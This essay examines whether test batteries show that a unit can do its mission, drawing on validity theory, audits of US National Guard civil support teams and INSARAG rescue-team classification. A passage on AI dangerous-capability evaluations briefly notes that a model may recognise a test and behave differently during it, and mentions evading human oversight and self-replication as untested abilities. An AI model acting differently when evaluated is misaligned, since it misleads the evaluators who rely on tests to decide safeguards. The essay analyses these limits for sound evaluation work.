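# The validity of test batteries as evidence that a unit can perform its mission

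## What it means for a test to show that a unit can do its job

A test battery is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, used to make one judgment about the team, organisation or machine that took it. Fire services and armies use test batteries to judge their teams, and AI developers to judge their models, largely because they cannot watch the real task beforehand. Validity concerns whether a result from the battery supports a conclusion about the real task. Psychologists developed the concept for school and personnel tests, and some AI researchers have recently adopted it.

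Suppose a search and rescue team of a few dozen people spends a day and a half in a staged exercise, with volunteers and dummies hidden in a pile of broken concrete and assessors filling in checklists. The team finds the casualties, cuts its way in, props up a leaning slab, and passes. International rescue teams earn their classification in exercises of roughly this kind. A month after the exercise, an earthquake flattens part of a city abroad, and a duty officer with little information beyond the exercise result has to decide whether to send the team.

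A unit is whatever the test judges, such as a team, a dog with its handler, an organisation or an AI system. The mission is the real task under real conditions, here finding and freeing living people in collapsed buildings where nobody has arranged the rubble. The exercise is supposed to measure the team's ability to do that. This ability is a construct, the psychologists' term for an attribute that nobody can observe directly. If somebody later recorded how the team did in the earthquake, in a form that could be compared with the exercise score, that record would be the criterion.

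Reliability is how consistent a score would be across different judges, tasks or occasions. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) illustrates it with an Army test on operating and maintaining a .38 calibre revolver. If a soldier's score depends on which tasks he happened to get, when or at which station he did them, or who scored them, the measurement is less dependable than its users would like. High reliability alone is little evidence that a unit can do its job, because three assessors can agree perfectly about how well a team handled an unrealistic rubble pile.

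Each kind of validity compares the test with something different. Content validity is how well the test's tasks cover what the mission demands, so an exercise without night work or aftershocks has gaps. Criterion validity is how well the score agrees with real performance, measured either at about the same time (concurrent) or later (predictive). Construct validity is how far the score reflects the intended ability rather than something else, such as earlier practice on the same rubble pile. External validity, a term more common in experimental research, is how far a result holds outside the conditions that produced it.

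### What exactly is valid

Most of these distinctions go back to a committee of the American Psychological Association that sat from 1950 to 1954. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which sets out when a tester needs construct validity. Testers who check a test against a criterion have to accept that criterion as a good measure of what matters, and those who rely on the test's content have to accept a defined universe of tasks from which the test is a sample. When neither the criterion nor the universe of tasks is fully acceptable, the tester has to argue from a pattern of evidence.

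Cronbach and Meehl give the invented example of a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no straight-line relation.) If the aim is only to predict sweating, nothing more needs explaining. But someone who offers the correlation as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider that it might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with classmates' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety then seems a good explanation of the results, and ambition a poor one. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the lawlike statements that connect a construct, such as anxiety, to observations and to other constructs. They held that a construct gets its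 meaning from its place in this network.

Cronbach and Meehl warned that "rationalization is not construct validation". They required that the steps of inference be explicit and public, that the network of theoretical claims connect to observations at some point, and that testers give up a claim if its predictions keep failing. For the rescue exercise, this approach yields predictions that could fail. Teams with earthquake experience should outscore newly formed ones, though not in every case. Training that improves field work should raise scores. If coaching raised scores without improving field work, that would count against the exercise, a point Cronbach and Meehl made about school tests.

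They also preferred estimating a test's degree of validity to declaring it valid or invalid, and they gave a way to put bounds on the estimate. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a test meant to measure it correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then creativity accounts for between 36 and 84 per cent of that variation, though the lower bound is tentative. One could treat a rescue exercise the same way, where familiarity with the training site takes the place of arithmetic knowledge.

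Forty years later, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) restated a position Messick had published in 1989, which combined the separate kinds of validity into one. He defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they base on it. Validity is therefore a property of the score's meaning and use, not of the exercise itself. The same pass might justify sending the team to a collapsed car park in the next county but not sending it abroad for ten days. Messick meant the principle to cover groups and realistic simulations as well as pupils and examination papers.

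Messick named two main things that go wrong with tests. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and leaves out parts of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to the ability. Scores fall when a science exam is needlessly hard to read, and rise when a musician has already practised the piece set for a sight-reading test. Messick thought this variance mattered especially in "authentic" simulations, where the setting supplies clues. For example, a team on a training ground can be fairly sure that the organisers have hidden someone for it to find.

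Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Their definition leaves out consequences and the weight of evidence. On this view, validation research should study how the attribute produces the score, and correlations with other attributes are secondary.

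They object that the alternative confuses being true with being well supported. *Whose consensus is it anyway?*, a paper on the same side of the dispute, distinguishes two meanings of "validity". One is a factual claim that a test measures what it purports to measure, and the other is an evaluative claim that an interpretation of the score is justifiable. *The end of construct validity* illustrates a problem with using only the evaluative meaning. Early chemists had instruments they took to measure phlogiston, the substance they thought burning bodies gave off. If validity is strength of evidence, their interpretations were valid until the theory was rejected, even though phlogiston never existed.

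That objection seems right within its limits, and it applies to some extent to rescue teams. "Rescue ability" may be one attribute of a team, or it may be a label for a dozen separate skills, some of which the team loses when two experienced people retire. The same doubt arises for AI models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) examined statistical methods that infer a few hidden abilities from models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. He found that the hidden ability these methods extract is often a stand-in for the model's size. Size may well cause good scores, but it is different from mathematical reasoning, even if the statistical factor is given that label.

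An exercise could fully satisfy the causal definition, with real skill in breaking concrete causing every difference in score, and the duty officer would still not know whether that skill is enough in a city without water or power. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it, and that each needs its own methods. This separation seems sensible. Borsboom and colleagues ask the better question about meaning, but Messick was right that use also needs a defence, whether or not we call that defence part of validity.

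In practice, all of them would send the officer looking for much of the same evidence. They differ on the order in which to look for it and on how to describe a mistake. Suppose the team goes and fails because its exercise scores had reflected its rehearsal at the exercise site. Borsboom and colleagues would say that the exercise never measured rescue ability. Messick would say that the judgment might have been reasonable on the evidence then available, and that new evidence has overturned it.

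### The rescue team's chain of inference

None of these definitions says where to begin. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, started from that complaint: the literature had plenty to offer on how to collect validity evidence and much less on which evidence a particular case requires. His remedy, which he developed in papers of 1992 and 2013, was to write out every claim that leads from what people did in the test to what someone decides about them, and then to check each claim. This is a validity argument. For the rescue team it goes roughly like this:

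1. What the team did on the rubble pile deserves the score that the assessors gave it.
2. The team would get about the same score on other exercises of the same kind.
3. A team with that expected score would perform well in a real collapse.
4. The duty officer should therefore send it.

Kane's names for the four inferences are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

Scoring needs evidence that the rules reward the right things and that assessors apply them consistently. To check consistency, two assessors can score the same team separately, or a third can rescore it from video. The method of combining marks also needs to be justified. Kane listed seven assumptions behind his example of a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus, but Messick noticed that he left out whether a simple total was appropriate. A total lets strength in some skills make up for weakness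 in others. That may do little harm in an algebra class, but a rescue team that searches very well and props up slabs badly can bury its own people, so a sound scoring rule might set a minimum for each skill.

Generalization requires repeated measurement, which long exercises limit. A day and a half on one site gives the assessors a great deal of detail about one problem on one occasion. Messick described the conflict between depth and breadth as a design problem that performance tests have to negotiate, because complex tasks take up the time that a wider sample of tasks would need. The direct evidence would be scores from the same team on different sites, with different kinds of collapse and different assessors, although even a large set of such scores would support only a claim about exercises.

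Using a rescue team's exercise results to predict how it will perform after an earthquake is extrapolation, and several kinds of evidence can support it. Evaluators can compare the exercise tasks with a careful description of what teams do on missions. They can also watch whether the team finds a casualty with a skill it will need abroad, such as using listening equipment, or by noticing where the assessors are standing. The best evidence comes from comparing past exercise scores with past missions, if there have been enough missions. Evaluators should separately list the differences between the two settings: a staged site has had a safety check, the exercise has a known end, and no relatives are standing at the edge of the rubble.

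Deciding whether to send a team depends on more than any measurement of the team can show. Somebody has to set a pass mark, the score at which a unit counts as able, by weighing the harm each kind of mistake would do. A team that cannot cope takes up food, transport and an airport slot. If an able team is left at home, people may also die. The decision depends on the alternatives as well, since a doubtful team that arrives within a day could be more useful than an excellent one that takes four. A correlation between score and performance does not provide this information. Schools had the same problem with readiness tests for young children. Even if low scorers later do worse in class, holding them back a year makes sense only if the extra year helps them.

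A chain like this is about as strong as its weakest link, so that link should get the most attention. Testing organisations are tempted to focus on agreement between assessors instead, because it is easier to study than performance in earthquakes. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) illustrates how losses compound in tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. If the choice of tasks loses 30 per cent of the valid signal, the simulated setting 20 per cent and the judging 25 per cent, then 42 per cent remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents the model as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it is doubtful that anyone can measure "valid signal" on a common scale across such different faults. The claim that losses compound is therefore easier to accept than the exact figure.

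### Certifying ability and certifying inability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a pathogen or breaking into the control systems of a power grid. The result helps determine whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or limits on who may use it. When the concern is what people could do with the model's help, evaluators measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the model than comparable people achieve without it.

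When a test checks whether a model can carry out a harmful act, the model is the unit and the act is the mission. Kane's chain still applies, but the conclusion is reversed. Certification, the formal declaration that a rescue team may deploy, relies on inferring from a passed test that the team can do its job. A developer who wants to release a model without the stronger safeguards has to infer from a failed test that the model cannot carry out the harmful act. Different faults in a test undermine these two inferences.

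Suppose half of all units are able to do their job. Let *a* be the share of able units that pass the test and *u* the share of unable units that pass. The probability that a unit is able is *a* / (*a* + *u*) if it passed and (1 − *a*) / ((1 − *a*) + (1 − *u*)) if it failed. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Test | Able units that pass (*a*) | Unable units that pass (*u*) | Able, given a pass | Able, given a fail |
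|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Too easy, or rehearsed | 99% | 70% | 59% | 3% |
| Misses much of what able units can do | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |

When a test is easy or rehearsed, a pass is little better than a coin toss as evidence that a unit can do its job, so it is a poor basis for certifying the unit. Clearing an AI model relies on the model failing the test. An easy test does not weaken that inference, because a model that fails even an easy test is very probably unable to do the task. If a test overlooks ability, a pass is strong evidence that the unit can do its job, but a failure is weak evidence that it can't, because more than a third of the units that fail are able to do it.

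Both faults occur in AI testing. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. On one set of airline-booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent, so those passes do not show skill at booking flights. Kearns also points to several studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically changes a model's results. One failure with one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

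Elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or further training, is therefore important. A rescue team does most of this work itself because it wants to pass, and the certifier worries that it has prepared for the exercise and not for earthquakes. A developer hoping to release a model has less reason to want a high score on a test of dangerous ability, but someone determined to misuse the model will later make the effort that was missing from the test. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently during it, a problem with no close parallel in a rescue team that wants its certificate.

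A narrow test weakens claims of both ability and inability, though for different reasons. A rescue mission needs search, cutting, medicine and supply, and a team that lacks one of them can still pass a narrow exercise. Causing harm usually takes only one route that works, and a narrow test can show a model failing on five routes but leave out the sixth. A claim of inability therefore has to cover every practicable way of doing the damage, including ways the testers have not thought of. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers may test for these privately, but a good record on public benchmarks is no reason to believe a model is incapable of them.

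The two claims also require different amounts of repetition. One clean success at making a working exploit, a piece of code that breaks into a system, is close to proof that the model can make one. Even if the model succeeded only once in twenty attempts, an attacker may also be able to try twenty times. The duty officer needs a team that succeeds nearly every time, so the team's test has to be repeated.

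### Why the criterion is so often missing

The obvious way to check whether a test shows that a unit can do its job is to compare scores with what happened on the mission. This is slow when missions are rare, since a staff trained to manage major disasters may wait decades for one. The comparison is also lopsided because teams that failed the exercise stay at home, so nobody learns how they would have done, and the teams that go mostly have similar, high scores. Messick lists small samples, unreliable or contaminated criteria and "highly restricted score ranges" among the reasons why testers may have to do without a criterion study. All of these arguably apply to rescue work.

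A mission's outcome is a poor measure of the team, because the number of people a team brings out alive depends on how the buildings fell, how many people were inside and how soon the plane landed. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's rigidity turned out to rest partly on the patient having straightened a skewed desk blotter. Armed forces have had trouble finding a good measure even for ordinary jobs, which people do every day. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), the American military's entrance test had most commonly been validated against training results, chiefly from written tests that miss much of what a job takes, such as physical coordination and problem solving. Psychologists call the difficulty of choosing a good measure of job performance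 the criterion problem. The National Academies describe a long dispute over whether the measure should be one number or several, and whether it should capture behaviour or economic value.

Some missions cannot be tested directly because the test would be unsafe, rather than because the mission is rare. Certifiers may not bury living people under unstable concrete to see whether a team gets them out, and laboratories may not let volunteers try to assemble a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help. Testers then use a harmless stand-in, and must also defend the claim that results on the stand-in predict performance on the mission.

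Catastrophic misuse of AI is a criterion event that must never happen, so waiting for data on it would defeat the purpose of testing. Good safeguards also make the record harder to interpret. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds protections and no attack follows, the warning could have been correct or a false alarm. An attack by someone using a model that had passed as safe would show that the clearance was wrong, but nobody would choose to allow that harm to get evidence about a test.

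In such cases, Messick advises relying more on the rest of the evidence, especially on what the test measures and how that construct relates to the mission, and making a compelling argument that the remaining evidence is enough. This can work in physics. Cronbach and Meehl observed that physicists treat the temperature of the sun and that of a gas at room temperature as the same quantity because a well-supported theory connects them, even though no single procedure measures both. Nothing as well supported connects a training ground to a ruined city, or a set of laboratory questions to an attack, so testers have to piece the connection together from partial comparisons.

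## Audits of how emergency response units are certified

An auditor can partly assess a certification scheme without a mission to compare it with, by reading its rules, finding out what happened in the tests, and asking whether a pass could support the conclusion that officials draw from it. American government auditors did this in 2001 for ten small military teams, and two later audits covered the same programme. The scheme for international rescue teams had a gentler review in 2020, based mostly on interviews with people who worked in it.

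### Ten teams without their laboratory

In March 1998 the US Secretary of Defense announced ten new units in the National Guard, the reserve force that state governors normally command. Their job was to help local authorities after an attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Each of these Weapons of Mass Destruction Civil Support Teams has 22 full-time members. A survey section in protective suits collects samples from the contaminated area. The team tries to identify the substance with its own instruments and help from outside laboratories, then advises the local commander.

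In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999, Congress barred a civil support team from responding to an emergency until the Secretary of Defense certified that it had the skills, training and equipment to be proficient in all mission requirements. Before certification could be requested, the Army also required a team to have a readiness rating of C3 or better, a successful external evaluation, and a letter from its own commander recommending certification. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Management of National Guard Weapons of Mass Destruction-Civil Support Teams* (2001) compared the Army's conditions with the law.

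The Army's readiness scale runs from C1 (fully combat ready) to C4 (not combat ready). A C1 unit can carry out its whole wartime mission, while a C3 unit can carry out many parts of it but not all. So a team rated C3 could meet the Army's condition and still fall short of the law by the Army's own definition. The auditors doubted that the readiness report suited such a small unit unless someone first defined which posts were critical, but they thought the law required at least C1.

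Although assessors watched the teams perform, the external evaluation was weaker evidence than it should have been, because the Army had designed these events to help commanders identify where their units needed more training. The events carried no certification status. Messick's point that validity belongs to a use of a score, not to the test, applies here. An exercise with half the equipment missing can still help a commander decide what to practise next month, but it gives almost no support for telling Congress that a team is proficient in everything.

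Much of the equipment was in fact missing. The audit gives these counts for the first ten teams at the time of their evaluations:

| Shortage | Teams out of ten |
|---|---|
| No mobile laboratory van | 10 |
| Too little personal protective equipment | 10 |
| No working link to outside laboratories | 9 |
| Too few hand-held tests for biological agents | 8 |
| Posts unfilled | 5 |

All ten teams passed. The lack of a laboratory van mattered most, since the van held the main instruments for identifying a substance on site. Some teams also lacked their medical officer, their nuclear medical science officer or members of the survey section. A team without the van could not have demonstrated its laboratory work, so the evaluators must have left that work out or accepted a substitute.

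US Army Forces Command, whose subordinate headquarters ran the evaluations, asked to postpone them until the equipment arrived, but the Army's Directorate of Military Support told it to go ahead. Planners had expected to certify the teams by fiscal year 2002, but the office in charge of the programme had moved the date up to 2000. Forces Command then offered to pay for a second, smaller evaluation with the van. Its subordinate headquarters offered re-evaluations to all ten teams, but only New York's accepted, possibly because a team that has already passed has little to gain from a harder test.

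The remaining condition was a letter from the unit's commander. By the time it was due, the commanders had met the other two conditions, and the auditors found that commanders felt undue pressure to recommend certification. It is hard to see what a letter written under that pressure, by the head of the unit being judged, could add.

The individual qualifications had a similar weakness. About 65 recruits needed the Army's specialist qualification in nuclear, biological and chemical defence. They took a three-week course and some National Guard training instead of the standard sixteen-week course. The Army Chemical School would not grant them the qualification on that basis, so the National Guard Bureau, which manages the Guard nationally, granted it.

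### The Army's defence

The Army rejected most of the criticism. It argued that the evaluations had confirmed that the teams could perform their mission even without some of their members, and that equipment shortages had little to do with training. It also said that Forces Command had no experts who could have assessed the procedures inside the van.

A team that completes a set of tasks without some of its people or equipment has shown more than a full team would by completing the same tasks, but only if the missing people or equipment would have made the tasks easier. When a task depends on them, it is left out of the test, and a pass then covers less of the mission.

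The Department of Defense Inspector General answered that nobody could have trained on the equipment before it arrived, because most of it was commercial and not standard in the Army. By the Army's count, 70 per cent of the 90 kinds of equipment each team received were commercial products. The auditors also repeated that the law required proficiency in all mission areas. The commanding general of the Fifth Army, one of the two headquarters that ran the evaluations, had already reported that the certification did not measure readiness "in objective terms".

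The equipment had problems that the evaluations appear to have missed. The van's computer could not pass data to the team's communications truck because the two ran different versions of Windows. The microscope for biological samples was too big for the space in the van. Members of the survey section carried two hours of air, but they had to walk at least 500 metres in, take samples, walk back and go through decontamination, which the auditors thought would probably take longer. Nobody had tested whether the teams' gas mask worked safely with the blower that came with it, and most teams intended to leave the blower off. An evaluation with everything present would probably have exposed some of these faults within a day.

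Disagreement about the mission made the dispute harder to settle. In August 2000 the director of the programme office told the auditors that the teams did not need the van or the communications truck, since their mission was to assess, advise and facilitate. The same office had promoted on-site identification of dangerous substances as one of the teams' main abilities, and the two vehicles had cost about $1.6 million per team. An evaluation without the van may have covered much of an advisory mission, but it left out a central part of the mission if the teams were also meant to identify substances. The office had not finished the teams' doctrine, the official account of their purpose and methods, so the evaluators had no settled list of tasks to test. Content validity is hard to judge without such a list.

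None of the faulty certificates took effect during the period the audit covers. By late January 2001, nine teams had requested certification, but the Defense Secretary had certified none. Seven of the requests had reached the Secretary's office, where officials asked for more documentation.

### Stricter rules and missing records

By 2006 the certification rules had changed. *Homeland Defense* (2006), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that 36 of the 55 teams then authorised held certificates. To earn one, a team had to have the people, equipment and training for its full mission, which matches the wording of C1. Army experts evaluated the team against a written training plan and returned every 18 months after certification. A team that lost too many key people had to be revalidated.

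One of the new requirements was that at least 85 per cent of a team's assigned members should have finished their individual training. A team of 22 can meet this requirement with three members still unfinished, since 86 per cent have completed the training. The auditors of 2001 had found that most of the critical specialist posts had one holder and no backup, so those three could include the team's only specialist in a critical post.

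GAO gathered data from 52 of the 55 teams, visited 14, and watched one evaluation, in which a team found and identified small amounts of chemical, biological and radiological material hidden in a large warehouse. This evaluation was a far better sample of the mission than one without a laboratory. GAO concluded that the certified teams were ready, meaning that they had the training, equipment and staff the programme required. State and local officials also spoke well of the teams, though mostly based on training with them.

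Of the team commanders who answered GAO's questions, 94 per cent called the external evaluation an accurate indicator of readiness. Commanders know their teams better than any outside evaluator does, but they owe their standing to these evaluations, and few could have compared a result with performance in a real attack. Some said the evaluations did not adequately test how a team worked under a civilian commander alongside many other agencies, the conditions team members expected on a real mission.

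The mission had not become much clearer either. In 2004 a National Guard Bureau official had told the states to reserve the teams for terrorism and deliberate attacks, but 61 per cent of the commanders who responded thought their job included accidents and natural events involving dangerous materials. Evaluators can hardly be sure they are covering the mission when commanders disagree about what it includes.

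The teams' deployments probably gave auditors little to check the evaluations against. GAO counted 5,094 deployments outside training between 2001 and 2005, but 81 per cent were "assist" missions, a category that includes technical advice by telephone, and only 405 were responses to a request for help with an incident. GAO described the evaluation data on missions and exercises as limited and often informal.

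Records were still poor six years later. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Better Oversight Needed for the National Guard's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2012) covers planning and reporting at four teams, but not certification. All four had plans for each phase of an operation. But for fiscal years 2008 to 2011, the National Guard Bureau had records of only 409 missions by these teams, while the teams' own records showed 640.

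Regulations required an after-action report for every response and every "stand-by" mission, in which a team waits at a large public event in case something happens. The four teams listed 199 such missions. They could produce reports for 45, and only 13 of those were complete. Only 11 of the 199 missions were responses, all by two of the teams, and two of those 11 had a complete report.

Poor record-keeping does not mean that the missions went badly. Some of the reports may once have existed, because the regulation in force for most of the period required teams to keep operational records for only two years. Some teams did not report because they misunderstood the rules or because nobody at the Bureau had asked them to. But only two full accounts were available for checking whether teams with good evaluations also responded well. Even the number of responses was uncertain, since the Bureau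 had recorded one team's stand-by mission as a response.

### How a rescue team earns its classification

Rescue teams that travel to collapsed buildings have a longer history of formal tests than teams that respond to chemical attacks. Until 2005, they classified themselves when they applied to join the United Nations (UN) directory. Since then, a team has been able to ask the International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG), a network of countries and organisations under the UN, for an external classification as light, medium or heavy. By the end of 2019 there were 56 classified teams.

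The team first assembles a portfolio of evidence on its organisation, training, equipment and procedures, and reviewers check it before the exercise. A mentor with experience of the scheme helps the team prepare, and INSARAG has required teams to have one since 2015. The secretariat follows the team's progress by conference call.

The team then completes a 36-hour exercise. Local organisers prepare the sites and scenarios, and the team has to set up a base, search, rescue, give medical care and manage its supplies as it would abroad. Classifiers from other countries' teams observe. Their own governments or organisations nominate them and pay their costs. Between 2015 and 2019, heavy teams had five to eleven classifiers and medium teams had five to ten.

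The classifiers work through a checklist and give each item a colour. Green means the team meets or exceeds the minimum standard. Yellow means it meets the standard but needs to improve, and the classifiers explain why in written advisory notes. Red means it falls short, and the team must then agree a corrective plan with the classifiers and its mentor. The standards concern results more than methods, so teams can use their own techniques and equipment. After five years the team must be reclassified, which involves another exercise.

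On paper, this scheme is much more careful than the Army's three conditions because it uses outside assessors, written standards and an expiry date. The people who have run the exercise are best placed to judge whether it works as intended.

### A review from the inside

For *INSARAG External Classification and Reclassification (IEC/IER) Review*, Moore and Denny (2020) interviewed members of INSARAG's secretariat and working groups, team leaders, mentors and classifiers, held small group discussions, and read more than 60 documents. An annex lists 53 classification reports from 2015 to 2019. They had to drop the idea of a wider survey because of the pandemic, and they acknowledge that experienced insiders may not represent the whole network. The secretariat and the chairs of INSARAG's groups commented on the drafts.

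The evaluators judged the scheme clearly "fit for purpose". Interviewees said that it made teams prepare properly, won political attention at home, and helped teams from different countries to work together. These benefits may be real, but a demanding scheduled assessment could produce them even if the assessors paid no attention. A scheme can improve every team that enters and still be poor at distinguishing good teams from bad ones, which a duty officer choosing between teams also needs it to do.

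The interviewees' criticisms are more informative than their praise, because they had good reason to favour a process that had classified their own teams. Some classifiers said that organisers made a large share of the scenarios easy, especially for teams renewing their classification. In some cases the organisers seemed to have built props to earn marks on the checklist, with little resemblance to what a team meets on a mission. Many teams also knew the sites too well.

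Some teams had also rehearsed the exercise meant to test their readiness for earthquakes. When classifiers asked for changes to an exercise, organisers refused, mainly because the team had practised the sequence several times and a change would disrupt its rhythm. This is an example of the easy or rehearsed test in the earlier table. Moore and Denny do not report how many exercises went this way.

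Search dogs are a clear example of preparation for the test alone. Heavy teams must have them, but according to the review, there is evidence that many teams struggle to maintain this capability and concentrate on it only for their classification. The classifiers may score the dogs correctly, but an officer who relies on that score two years later may be counting on a capability the team no longer has.

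Interviewees also described a problem with mentors. They highly valued mentors' help before the exercise, but said that some went on coaching their teams during it. Moore and Denny find this understandable, because mentors invest a lot of time and some of their reputation in a team. It is still a problem, because the mentor will not be with the team when it deploys abroad.

### Classifiers who disagree, and a colour they avoid

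Moore and Denny's interviewees talked about classifiers more than any other subject. They described different standards and approaches, unfamiliarity with the guidelines, and in some cases weak English, although the reports are written in English. INSARAG trained the classifier team leaders and the mentors, but left the training of other classifiers to whoever had nominated them. The team leaders also differed from one another.

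In 2017, five classifiers gave one team 23 advisory notes. In 2018, a group of at least eleven gave another team five. The first team was being classified for the first time and the second was renewing, so there could easily be a real difference between the teams. The difference could also come from the classifiers. The review describes no exercise that two groups scored separately, so we can't tell from the classification reports how much the result depends on who does the scoring.

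Classifiers' reluctance to mark an item red probably does more damage. A red mark can lead to a deferral, which everyone sees as a failure, after a team has spent years and a good deal of public money preparing. The 2020 edition of INSARAG's guidelines clarified what should follow a red mark, but classifiers told Moore and Denny that they would still hesitate to give one. This may be partly because their own teams face the same process, though the review does not make that connection.

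If classifiers avoid red, they are left with green and yellow, which both mean that the team has met the standard. Able and unable teams then pass at nearly the same rate, so the duty officer learns very little from a pass. The published figures can't show how often classifiers avoid red, because they count 56 successful first classifications and 49 reclassifications between 2005 and 2019 but leave out the teams that failed or had to wait.

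Teams still compete over how many yellows they received, and some countries have used the colours to apply for more funding. Moore and Denny dislike the competition and suggest reconsidering the colours in favour of fuller advisory notes. Fuller notes would help a team improve, but they would not help decide whether to send it, because that decision depends on somebody being willing to write that a team is not good enough.

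The paper's 21 recommendations include formal training for classifiers, standard documents for planning exercises, and a clearer account of what mentors may do. The paper also reports a suggestion that classifiers visit the sites on the first day of a reclassification and design a task of their own, which would provide a little of the benefit of covert and no-notice tests. INSARAG could make such changes when it revises its checklist each year. The pandemic pushed most of the exercises planned for 2020 into 2021.

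### Medical teams

The World Health Organization (WHO) worked closely with INSARAG and used several ideas from its scheme in a classification of emergency medical teams, which treat patients after disasters and during epidemics. The 2010 Haiti earthquake prompted this work, because foreign medical teams arrived in large numbers and their quality varied greatly. WHO published minimum standards in 2013 and revised them in 2021.

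The standards sort teams by the care they can give. A Type 1 team treats outpatients, a Type 2 team adds surgery and inpatient beds, and a Type 3 team provides the more complex care of a referral hospital. A team that wants to join the list works with a mentor and gathers documents to show that it meets the standards. WHO staff and experienced members of other teams then visit the team to inspect its equipment and question its staff. Classification lasts five years, as it does for rescue teams.

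Reviewers can verify some of these requirements directly, such as the minimum of 20 inpatient beds for a Type 2 team. The team must also be able to perform seven major operations a day, but there are no patients at a site visit, so reviewers have to infer that ability from the number of surgeons, the stocks, the sterilising equipment and the written procedures. This inference is reasonable up to a point, since a team can't do the work without a steriliser. But a team that has one may still be slow or badly organised, and a site visit is a poor way to detect this.

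### How long a certificate remains true

All of these certificates also become weaker evidence as team members leave. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of a team's members leave every year. About 72 per cent of the people who passed the test are still there after 18 months, and about 33 per cent after five years. New members may be as good as the old ones, and the team's procedures may survive, but after five years the certificate is based on a test that most of the team never took.

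Under INSARAG's original plan, a team would renew its classification after five years and go through a complete new classification after ten, partly because its people would have changed. In 2001 the US Army considered certification a one-time requirement for its Civil Support Teams, although the auditors pointed out that it imposed recurring tests on tank and artillery crews. By 2006 certification was still formally a single event, but teams were also evaluated every 18 months and revalidated after losing key people, which served much of the purpose of a renewal.

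Retesting a unit when it loses key people seems more sensible than retesting only on a fixed schedule. In a team of 22, the only person who understands radiation medicine can leave a week after an evaluation. Skills also fade in people who stay. Experts at an Army test centre told the 2001 auditors that even experienced instructors had trouble with the hand-held tests for biological agents, which often gave false results, and that using them reliably took constant practice.

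A unit's equipment can also change after it is certified. The first ten Civil Support Teams received their vans after they had passed, so the evaluation did not cover the teams as they were later equipped. Rescue teams told Moore and Denny that the checklist made them repeat basic tasks they had already done on real deployments, such as building a base, and left little time to show newer equipment such as drones.

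INSARAG's answer is "pre-greening", which the 2020 guidelines describe briefly. The mentor collects evidence that a team already meets certain standards, and the classifiers can accept those items before the exercise begins. This is attractive for validity because the evidence can include a team's performance on actual missions. It also frees time for harder tasks. But it gives the mentor more influence, and some mentors already had trouble staying neutral during the exercise.

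INSARAG could not easily remedy this by testing teams more often. Moore and Denny cite an estimate that its secretariat can manage at most 15 classifications and reclassifications a year. Renewing 56 teams on a five-year cycle already takes up about 11 of those. Renewing them every 18 months, as the Civil Support Teams do, would require about 37 a year. Some European teams have saved money by combining their reclassification with exercises that the European Union already runs. Problems that classifiers find may have to wait until the next reclassification. Moore and Denny found no process for following them up sooner, even when they affected safety.

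A certificate can also be out of date by the time a team departs. INSARAG expects a team to deploy as it was classified, unless the affected country asks for a smaller one. Interviewees said teams broke this rule after the earthquakes in Padang in 2009, Haiti in 2010 and Nepal in 2015, for instance by arriving without all the functions they were classified for. As of 2020, INSARAG had never issued a warning or withdrawn a team's status.

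### What auditors cannot see

No team had the mobile laboratory in 2001, so the auditors could be sure that a pass did not show proficiency with it. They could not tell whether the teams would have failed with it, and some might have used it well as soon as it arrived. An audit that finds a fault in a test removes a reason to believe that a unit is capable, and leaves the unit's ability about as uncertain as it was before the test.

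A clean audit is limited evidence that a team can perform its mission. GAO could confirm that a team had its staff, van and training, and could watch it find hidden samples in a warehouse. The same team might still give a fire chief poor advice under the pressure of a real emergency involving several agencies. Judging that requires evidence from the field, and the performance of classified teams in real disasters is a separate body of evidence.

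For rescue teams, even the right records would be hard to interpret. Moore and Denny concede that the impact of international teams is difficult to predict or quantify, and that these teams save few people compared with local rescuers. They recommend reviewing future deployments, with comments from the UN and the governments that coordinate the response, to check whether teams kept to the terms of their classification. But a team could keep to those terms and still save nobody, so it would be more useful to record what each team attempted at each site, how long it took and what went wrong, in a form that can be compared with the team's checklist. In 2012 the National Guard Bureau agreed to do something similar by clarifying its reporting rules and reviewing mission reports periodically.

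## Comparisons of test content with the job

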